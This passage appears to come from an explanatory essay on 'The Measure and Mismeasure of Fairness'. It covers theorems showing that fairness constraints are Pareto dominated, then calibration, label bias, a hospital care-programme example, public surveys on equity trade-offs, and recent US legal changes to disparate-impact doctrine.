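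Theorem 17 generalises this. For almost every population, any feasible policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds is strongly Pareto dominated. The same is true of conditional principal fairness and many forms of path-specific fairness, which also impose more conditions than there are cut-offs. The result doesn't depend on the definitions being causal, and the paper proves it for ordinary equalized odds in an appendix. Unlike the earlier impossibility theorems, this one shows a conflict between a single fairness definition and what decision-makers want. Nilforoshan and colleagues first published it in 2022, in a paper that won an Outstanding Paper award at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

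The proof for counterfactual equalized odds starts with one population. The number of places and the equality for one type of applicant, say would-be graduates, leave at most one efficient policy that could satisfy the constraint. The authors then alter the population slightly among would-be dropouts only, in ways that leave this policy the same but move some people across its cut-offs. Almost all of these changes break the equality for would-be dropouts. The last step extends the result from these small families of populations to all populations.

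### What "almost every" leaves out

As in Theorem 9, "almost every" means that a population picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist. For example, if both groups had the same distribution of chances, one cut-off for everyone would satisfy counterfactual equalized odds and be efficient.

The theorem also assumes that applicants' utilities are spread smoothly, with no large group of people tied at one value. A college that rates applicants from one to five will have many ties at its cut-off. It may be able to meet the extra conditions without losing any utility by choosing among the tied applicants. "The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" treats such ties as corner cases, but many institutions use coarse ratings.

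For path-specific fairness, the theorem requires that W, the summary of traits that the definition conditions on, take finitely many values and not reveal race. This excludes counterfactual fairness as the paper defines it, because there W is everything the college observes. The text introducing the theorem nevertheless mentions counterfactual fairness. Theorem 11 covers most of the excluded cases. But if a change of race would shift every score by the same amount, Theorem 11 allows a pair of cut-offs, which can be efficient.

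Theorem 17 assumes that utility is a sum over applicants, so each additional target-group student is worth the same to a given committee member. But someone might care a lot about the first hundred such students and less about the next hundred. Corollary 18 covers anyone whose satisfaction rises with both the total academic index and the number of target-group students, even if the rates of increase vary. For almost every population, the best policy for such a person violates every fairness definition in Theorem 17.

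### Definitions that can be efficient

When there are two groups, demographic parity, equal false positive rates and counterfactual predictive parity each add only one condition. The number of places adds a second. An efficient policy has two cut-offs, one for each group, so it can sometimes satisfy both conditions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say this, and Theorem 17 does not cover these three definitions.

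In the invented example, demographic parity leads to cut-offs of 75% and 50%, with 125 students admitted from each group. A committee member with λ = 0.25 would choose the same policy. The defence of fairness rules as arbiters partly holds here, because demographic parity selects one point on the frontier and no other policy would please every member more. But by adopting it, the committee in effect agrees that an additional target-group student is worth a quarter of a graduate, and nothing in demographic parity justifies that weight. In another population, the same rule would imply a different weight.

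Counterfactual predictive parity does worse. Proposition 20 considers two groups whose chances of graduating follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If the target group has a lower average chance and the two curves have the same concentration parameter, every policy that satisfies counterfactual predictive parity is strongly Pareto dominated. The 2022 version needed further restrictions on the shape of the curves, which the 2023 version drops.

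This happens because the definition compares rejected applicants. Under a single cut-off, rejected applicants from the target group would have a lower average chance of graduating than the other rejected applicants. To equalize these averages, the college has to reject stronger applicants from the target group and admit weaker ones from the other group. The two groups in the invented example have slightly different concentration parameters, but the target group still faces a higher cut-off. Under the constraint, the cut-offs are 71% for the target group and 58% for everyone else, and only 41 target-group students get in. One cut-off for everyone would admit 67 of them and produce slightly more graduates.

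### A case without a proof

In Theorem 17, the value of admitting someone with given traits is the same in every population. A committee might instead value test scores only because they predict graduation. How much it values a score of 80 then depends on how often people with that score graduate, which varies between populations. This complicates the proof, because changing the population would also change the committee's preferences. Corbett-Davies and colleagues leave this case open, although they expect the result to hold.

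The gap is relevant to the paper's main example, because the simulated committee's academic index is an estimate of the chance of graduation. For any index fixed in advance, the populations in which it exactly matches the true graduation rate at every score are also infinitely rare, so they could all be among the exceptions that "almost every" allows.

Proposition 19 is partial evidence that they are not. It uses the utilities in the formula above, with r(x) as the true chance of graduating, and assumes that the chances in each of the two groups follow a beta distribution, which has two parameters. For almost every choice of the four parameters, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds is strongly Pareto dominated. The invented example meets these assumptions. The proposition doesn't cover the other fairness definitions in Theorem 17 or populations whose chances follow other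 distributions.

### Are the premises reasonable?

Theorem 17 does not establish how much a committee would lose. In the invented example, the best policy under counterfactual equalized odds produces 190 graduates, while an efficient policy with the same number of target-group students would produce 196. A committee might well give up 3% of its graduates for a rule it could explain to applicants. But a lottery produces 104 graduates, while an efficient policy with equal diversity would produce 193. Both policies are strongly Pareto dominated, so knowing only that a policy is dominated is a poor guide to whether it is tolerable.

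The theorem also covers only constraints that require exact equality. Suppose a regulator allowed the groups' admission rates to differ by up to four percentage points among would-be graduates and among would-be dropouts. The efficient policy with cut-offs of 73% and 52% would then pass, since its rates for would-be dropouts are about 7% and 11%. If the regulator allowed only one point, no efficient policy would pass. Whether the critique extends to approximate rules, as Corbett-Davies and co-authors believe, therefore depends on the tolerance and the data.

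The assumption that committee members agree on how to rank applicants within each group is stronger than it looks. The academic index can include extracurricular activities as well as grades, but every member has to accept the same index. One member might prefer applicants who are most likely to graduate, and another might prefer those who would graduate only if this college admitted them. These two members could rank the same two applicants in opposite orders, so a swap that one considered an improvement would seem worse to the other, and Proposition 15 would no longer apply. Principal fairness separates applicants by what would happen to them under each decision, so its supporters may well have preferences of this second kind.

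The most serious objection is that none of the utilities includes fairness itself. Someone can value both academic preparedness and diversity and also think that equally able applicants should have the same chance of admission whatever their race. That person might accept a slightly weaker class to achieve this, and the theorem doesn't show that they are mistaken. The abstract of the 2022 paper therefore goes too far when it says that every stakeholder who is neutral or positive about both preparedness and diversity would disfavour causally fair policies. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that people may favour a procedure on principle, or because it builds trust, but object that supporters of the popular definitions have often not explained the ethical basis for them.

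Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, consider a decision maker, such as a bank, that wants both a high return and a good score on some measure of fairness between groups. They prove that efficient policies again have a separate cut-off for each group. The proof resembles the swap argument, except that each change keeps a group's average benefit constant instead of the number of places. In their synthetic example, the bank gains 1 from each good loan and loses 0.5 from each bad one, so with no concern for fairness it would lend to everyone with at least a one-third chance of repaying. They tested about four million pairs of cut-offs, and when they measured fairness by the difference in acceptance rates, the Pareto frontier included a policy with exact demographic parity.

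This supports the objection for demographic parity, but less clearly for equalized odds, because the fairness score in Wilms and Heitz compares one average per group and equalized odds compares two. Another of their results is awkward for anyone who wants to add fairness to the list of goals. Under some measures of benefit, an efficient policy accepts applicants whose chance of success is below a cut-off and rejects those above it. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors exclude such policies by assuming that everyone prefers the stronger of two applicants from the same group.

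All these results assume a fixed pool of applicants. In practice, students may study more or less, or not apply at all, depending on the admissions rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) examines the older conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity when people respond to the rule. A designer who can also change what is at stake in the decision, such as the size of a reward or penalty, can always satisfy both criteria. The disparity then moves from the decisions to their consequences, because the same decision can harm or benefit one group more than another. The result doesn't contradict Theorem 17, which holds behaviour and stakes fixed, but it suggests that the counting argument could lead to a different conclusion for an institution that can adjust more than its cut-offs.

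## Judging algorithms by their consequences

A hospital or college that gives up formal fairness constraints still needs a way to choose a policy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues propose that the institution estimate how each policy would affect people and choose the one whose results it prefers. They contrast this with judging a decision by the process that led to it, and find both approaches in American law.

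### Process and outcomes

The doctrine of disparate treatment mainly concerns how decisions are made. The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment restricts government policies that explicitly refer to race or gender, and statutes put similar limits on private companies. A policy that uses neither these traits nor an obvious proxy is usually allowed under the doctrine, even if its results are much worse for one group.

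Disparate impact is about outcomes. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company's rule requiring a high school diploma for promotion. The rule didn't mention race, but it left few Black employees eligible, and the Court found it had little to do with job performance. The company's motive was irrelevant. The doctrine forbids only unjustified disparities, so the rule would have been lawful if the job had needed a diploma.

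Economists also look at outcomes and distinguish two kinds of discrimination. An employer who gives up profit to avoid hiring well-qualified minority applicants has a "taste" for discrimination. A car insurer that charges men more because they have more accidents practises statistical discrimination. Both may break the law because they explicitly use a protected trait. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors argue that using such a trait can be acceptable if it leads to good outcomes, as in diabetes screening.

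"The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" classifies nearly all the formal definitions of fairness as being about process rather than consequences. This clearly fits blinding and counterfactual fairness, which try to remove the influence of race from decisions, but the fit is less obvious for equal error rates, which depend on outcomes. The paper justifies including them by pointing to inframarginality, which makes error rates a poor guide to whether decisions are good for a group's members. A defender could reply that jailing harmless people is a consequence, and that a false positive rate measures how often it happens. Inframarginality is a stronger objection to error rates than the label "process" is.

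### Four tasks for a designer

"The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" acknowledges that weighing consequences is harder than applying a formal definition and doesn't scale easily. It asks designers to state the trade-offs, check calibration, collect suitable data and choose the right target of prediction.

"The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" argues that a college should usually choose a policy on the Pareto frontier if it can calculate the frontier. If it can't, even an informal list of its goals and how they conflict makes it less likely to adopt a plainly bad policy.

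To check calibration, they suggest plotting predicted risk against actual outcomes for each group, or running a regression:

Y = α + β · s + γ · 1[person is in the group].

Here s is the risk score, and a γ close to zero suggests that people with the same score have similar outcomes in both groups. For COMPAS, if the ten-percentage-point gap in reoffending between men and women with a score of seven held at every score, γ for women would be about −0.10. The regression measures only the average gap, so γ could be close to zero even if scores were too high for low-risk women and too low for high-risk women. The plot would show this problem. A designer who can't add group membership to the model can sometimes fix miscalibration by adding other traits that explain the difference.

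A lender can discriminate even with calibrated scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a bank that wants to avoid Black borrowers, who mostly live in ZIP codes with high default rates. To use invented numbers, suppose the bank lends to anyone with a default risk below 10%. In one of these ZIP codes, half the applicants have a 5% risk and half have a 25% risk, whatever their race. The bank could tell them apart by their finances, but it uses only the ZIP code, gives everyone there a score of 15% and rejects them all. The score is calibrated, because Black and White applicants who receive it both default 15% of the time. The bank gives up profitable customers to avoid Black borrowers, which is taste-based discrimination and closely resembles the illegal practice of redlining.

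Carelessness can have a similar effect. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors added errors to the age and body mass index of Asian patients in the diabetes data. The model's estimates for these patients moved towards the group's average, and 97% of them exceeded the screening cut-off, compared with 81% with accurate data. Many patients would have taken a needless test, but the scores were still calibrated.

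"The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" recommends training models on data from a representative sample of the population, where this is affordable. Commercial speech recognition systems transcribed Black speakers less accurately than White speakers, probably because developers had too few recordings of African American Vernacular English. Past decisions can also leave gaps in the data. A college that has only admitted students from certain high schools doesn't know how students from other schools would have done, and its model may underrate strong applicants from those schools.

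People often want designers to use representative data and also to leave out race. "The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" argues that these two demands are in tension. If race added no information about the outcome, a model trained only on White men could in principle work for everyone, given enough examples. Representative data matter most when race is predictive, which is also when the case for using race is strongest.

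### When the recorded outcome is wrong

A model can only learn to predict what someone has recorded. A judge wants to know whether a defendant would commit a crime if released, but the data contain arrests and convictions. American police are much more likely to arrest Black and Hispanic people for drug crimes than White people who commit the same offences. A model that predicts drug arrests will therefore tend to underestimate the risk that White defendants pose. "The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" calls this mismatch label bias.

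Bias in the recorded outcome, Y, is a serious problem for the whole approach, because every cut-off in the paper depends on an estimate of risk. If Y is biased, a model that predicts it accurately reproduces the bias. Checking calibration doesn't reveal the bias, since the check uses the same records.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that designers can often find a better target. The racial distribution of people arrested for violent crimes is consistent with victims' reports and with what people say about their own offending, so violent arrests seem a less biased measure than drug arrests. In lending, a missed payment is close to what the bank cares about. This is a good reply when the records can be compared with independent evidence, such as victims' reports. Without such evidence, nobody knows how biased the estimates are, and it is hard to say which policy has better consequences.

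### The hospital case

"The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" combines these points in an example from a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. A hospital runs a programme that gives extra help to patients with complex medical needs. The data are a synthetic version of the records of about 43,000 White and 5,600 Black patients, and the paper assumes the programme has places for 2% of them, or about 1,000 people.

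Corbett-Davies and his co-authors began with a model that predicts whether a patient's costs will be among the highest 10%. The model doesn't use race, but it was calibrated for both racial groups, so leaving race out did little harm here.

A hospital worried about missing people who need help might require equal false negative rates, which means enrolling the same share of each race among patients who turn out to have high costs. The best policy that meets this requirement enrols 747 high-cost patients and 113 Black patients. Enrolling the patients with the highest predicted risk, without the constraint, would reach 758 high-cost patients and 205 Black patients. Black patients are more likely to have high costs, so the unconstrained policy misses a smaller share of high-cost patients among them than among White patients. Equalising the rates therefore means requiring a higher predicted risk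 for Black patients, which moves 92 places from Black patients to White patients.

The hospital could decide to equalise error rates only when they are higher for Black patients. They are higher among women aged 25 to 34, where Black patients have lower costs, and equalising them in that group increases Black enrolment. Corbett-Davies and co-authors agree that enrolling more Black patients might be reasonable, but they see no reason to stop at the point where the error rates match. Another problem with the constraint is that it can favour either race in the same hospital, depending on which patients an analyst includes.

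In all these figures, the outcome that matters is cost. But among patients with the same predicted chance of high costs, Black patients are considerably more likely to have at least five active chronic conditions, probably because they have worse access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally ill white patients. If the aim is to help the sickest patients, Black patients are ranked too low even under the policy that enrols 205 of them. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore suggested predicting health instead of cost.

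Corbett-Davies and his co-authors go further, because the sickest patients aren't necessarily the ones the programme would help most. For each patient they estimated

Ŷ(1) − Ŷ(0),

the change in the chance of having complex medical needs if the patient enrols. Its correlation with the patient's current number of chronic conditions was only 0.05. A hospital that chose patients by counting their conditions could therefore miss many who would benefit more.

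The estimate comes from a simple regression, and "The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" leaves a proper causal analysis outside its scope. If doctors had reasons for enrolling some patients and not others, the estimate could reflect those reasons as well as the programme's effect. Some people also think the sickest patients should come first even if others would benefit more, and better data wouldn't settle that ethical question.

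### Who decides what matters?

Before designers can weigh an algorithm's consequences, someone has to decide how much each one matters. "The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" suggests borrowing from the way democracies make policy, and cites two surveys of the public.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Be Fair*, consider a programme that gives people free rides to court. Defendants who miss a court date can go to jail, and a fixed budget prevents the most absences if it is spent on people who live nearby. Using data from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, they calculated that the most efficient way to spend $50,000 would give White clients an average of $6.86 each and Vietnamese clients $4.54, because Vietnamese clients tend to live further from the courthouse.

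They describe a policymaker's preferences with a formula that, in this example, amounts to

U(d) = E[benefit] − Σ λ_g · |average spending on group g − average spending on everyone|.

The sum runs over the groups, and a larger λ_g means the policymaker will give up more court appearances to make spending more equal. Once someone has chosen these weights, a standard method called linear programming can find the best policy in seconds, even with a thousand types of client.

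To see what weights people might choose, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues surveyed 297 Americans about an imaginary place with equal numbers of Black and White clients, where the Black clients live further from court. Respondents chose from five policies on the Pareto frontier. The vast majority gave up some court appearances to spend more on Black clients. The average choice was close to equal spending among both Democrats and Republicans, though opinions varied widely within each party. (The preprint that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues first posted in 2021 describes a smaller survey, of 136 people, that asked about shares of rides instead of spending.)

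In *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023) studied GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food stamps and advertises on Google. In San Diego, recruiting one more Spanish speaker cost as much as recruiting three or six English speakers, depending on how the service bid for ads. In a survey with 1,532 eligible respondents, all Democrats or Republicans, each person compared six ways to spend the budget, two at a time. Some saw the real prices and others saw invented ones.

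With the real prices, only a minority preferred to recruit as many people as possible. This was an estimated 26% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans when the price ratio was three to one, and 27% and 48% when it was six to one. GetCalFresh has since changed its budget to make Spanish speakers' share of its recruits roughly match their share of people in poverty, which is 23% in San Diego.

The surveys show that people can make these choices, but they also raise doubts about using the answers. When Koenecke and colleagues asked people to choose between recruiting one Spanish speaker and three or six English speakers, most respondents in both parties chose the English speakers. The same people had often preferred a more balanced policy when they saw the totals. A designer who asked only one of these questions would get the wrong idea of what respondents wanted.

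Support may not carry over to other decisions either. In the same survey, only 16% of Democrats and 2% of Republicans thought race should be a major factor in college admissions, the paper's main example of a trade-off. And perhaps designers shouldn't follow every preference. When the researchers reversed the prices so that English speakers cost more to recruit, some respondents still wanted to recruit as many of them as possible.

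Koenecke and colleagues also ask whose preferences should count. They say the views of the people most affected are especially important, but they didn't have the money to translate the survey into Spanish or to target people who receive food stamps.

The results fit a little awkwardly with criticism of formal rules, since the average respondent in the court survey chose something close to equal spending, and many in the other survey liked proportional recruitment. Equal spending was the third of five options, though, and people often pick the middle of a scale. The respondents also knew what would be lost by choosing equality in each case, whereas a formal rule requires equality however much is lost.

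### Trust and perceptions of fairness

Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept trust in a procedure as a possible reason for blinding, and that trust is itself a consequence to weigh. Patients might be more willing to see a doctor if they know that an algorithm ignores their race. Blinding would be easy to justify on these grounds in the hospital example, since the blind model was already calibrated. In the diabetes example, the gain in trust would have to outweigh the harm from worse screening.

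In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 85 people, most of whom had some technical background, about the fairness of an imaginary system for detecting cancer in two racial groups. The 28 questions gave different combinations of how accurate a model would be if trained on each group alone and how much training data each group had. In one question, the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B, and Race A had three times as much data. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems from 1 to 7. One was 88% accurate for both groups, one was 83% accurate for both, and one kept the gap at 88% and 78%.

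When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred systems that treated the groups equally. When the models' accuracy differed, the system that preserved the gap had the highest average rating, although its lead over the system with high accuracy for both groups was statistically weak. Participants were more comfortable with a gap when accuracy was higher for the group with less data, perhaps because a shortage of data couldn't explain the gap.

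Tong and colleagues conclude that people don't simply equate fairness with parity, which fits the argument from inframarginality. But the ratings don't support consequentialism. Participants tended to rate a system with 88% accuracy for both groups as less fair than one with 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B, even though the first is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. The researchers suggest that people were anchored to the original figures.

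The study has other limits. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 295 didn't finish or failed the checks. The questions were about accuracy, and participants never learned how common cancer was in each group, so the study tested inframarginality only indirectly. The researchers also didn't measure trust.

### What the law allows

Efficient admissions policies generally need a separate cut-off for each group. American colleges can no longer set separate cut-offs by race, because in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) the Supreme Court barred them from explicitly considering race in admissions. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues note, colleges may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, and may seek economic or geographic diversity. The paper's mathematics would work equally well if the target group were applicants from poor families.

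The ruling makes Theorem 17 less useful as practical advice about race, because the policy that everyone on the committee would prefer may be illegal. The formal definitions have the same problem, since a college would usually need race-specific cut-offs to satisfy demographic parity or equalized odds.

Disparate impact, the legal doctrine closest to the paper's approach, has also lost support in the federal government. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". That December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed this liability from its regulations under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers organisations receiving federal money. The department argued that fear of liability pushes these organisations to take race into account.

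The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made a similar change to its credit rules, effective July 21, 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the law. Neither rule changes Title VII, the employment law behind *Griggs*.

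The change in credit rules affects cases like the bank that scores people by ZIP code. Under a disparate-impact standard, rejected applicants could point to the pattern of refusals and ask the bank to justify ignoring everything else it knew about them. If courts accept the new rule, applicants will have to prove that the bank meant to discriminate, and the bank can answer that its scores are calibrated.
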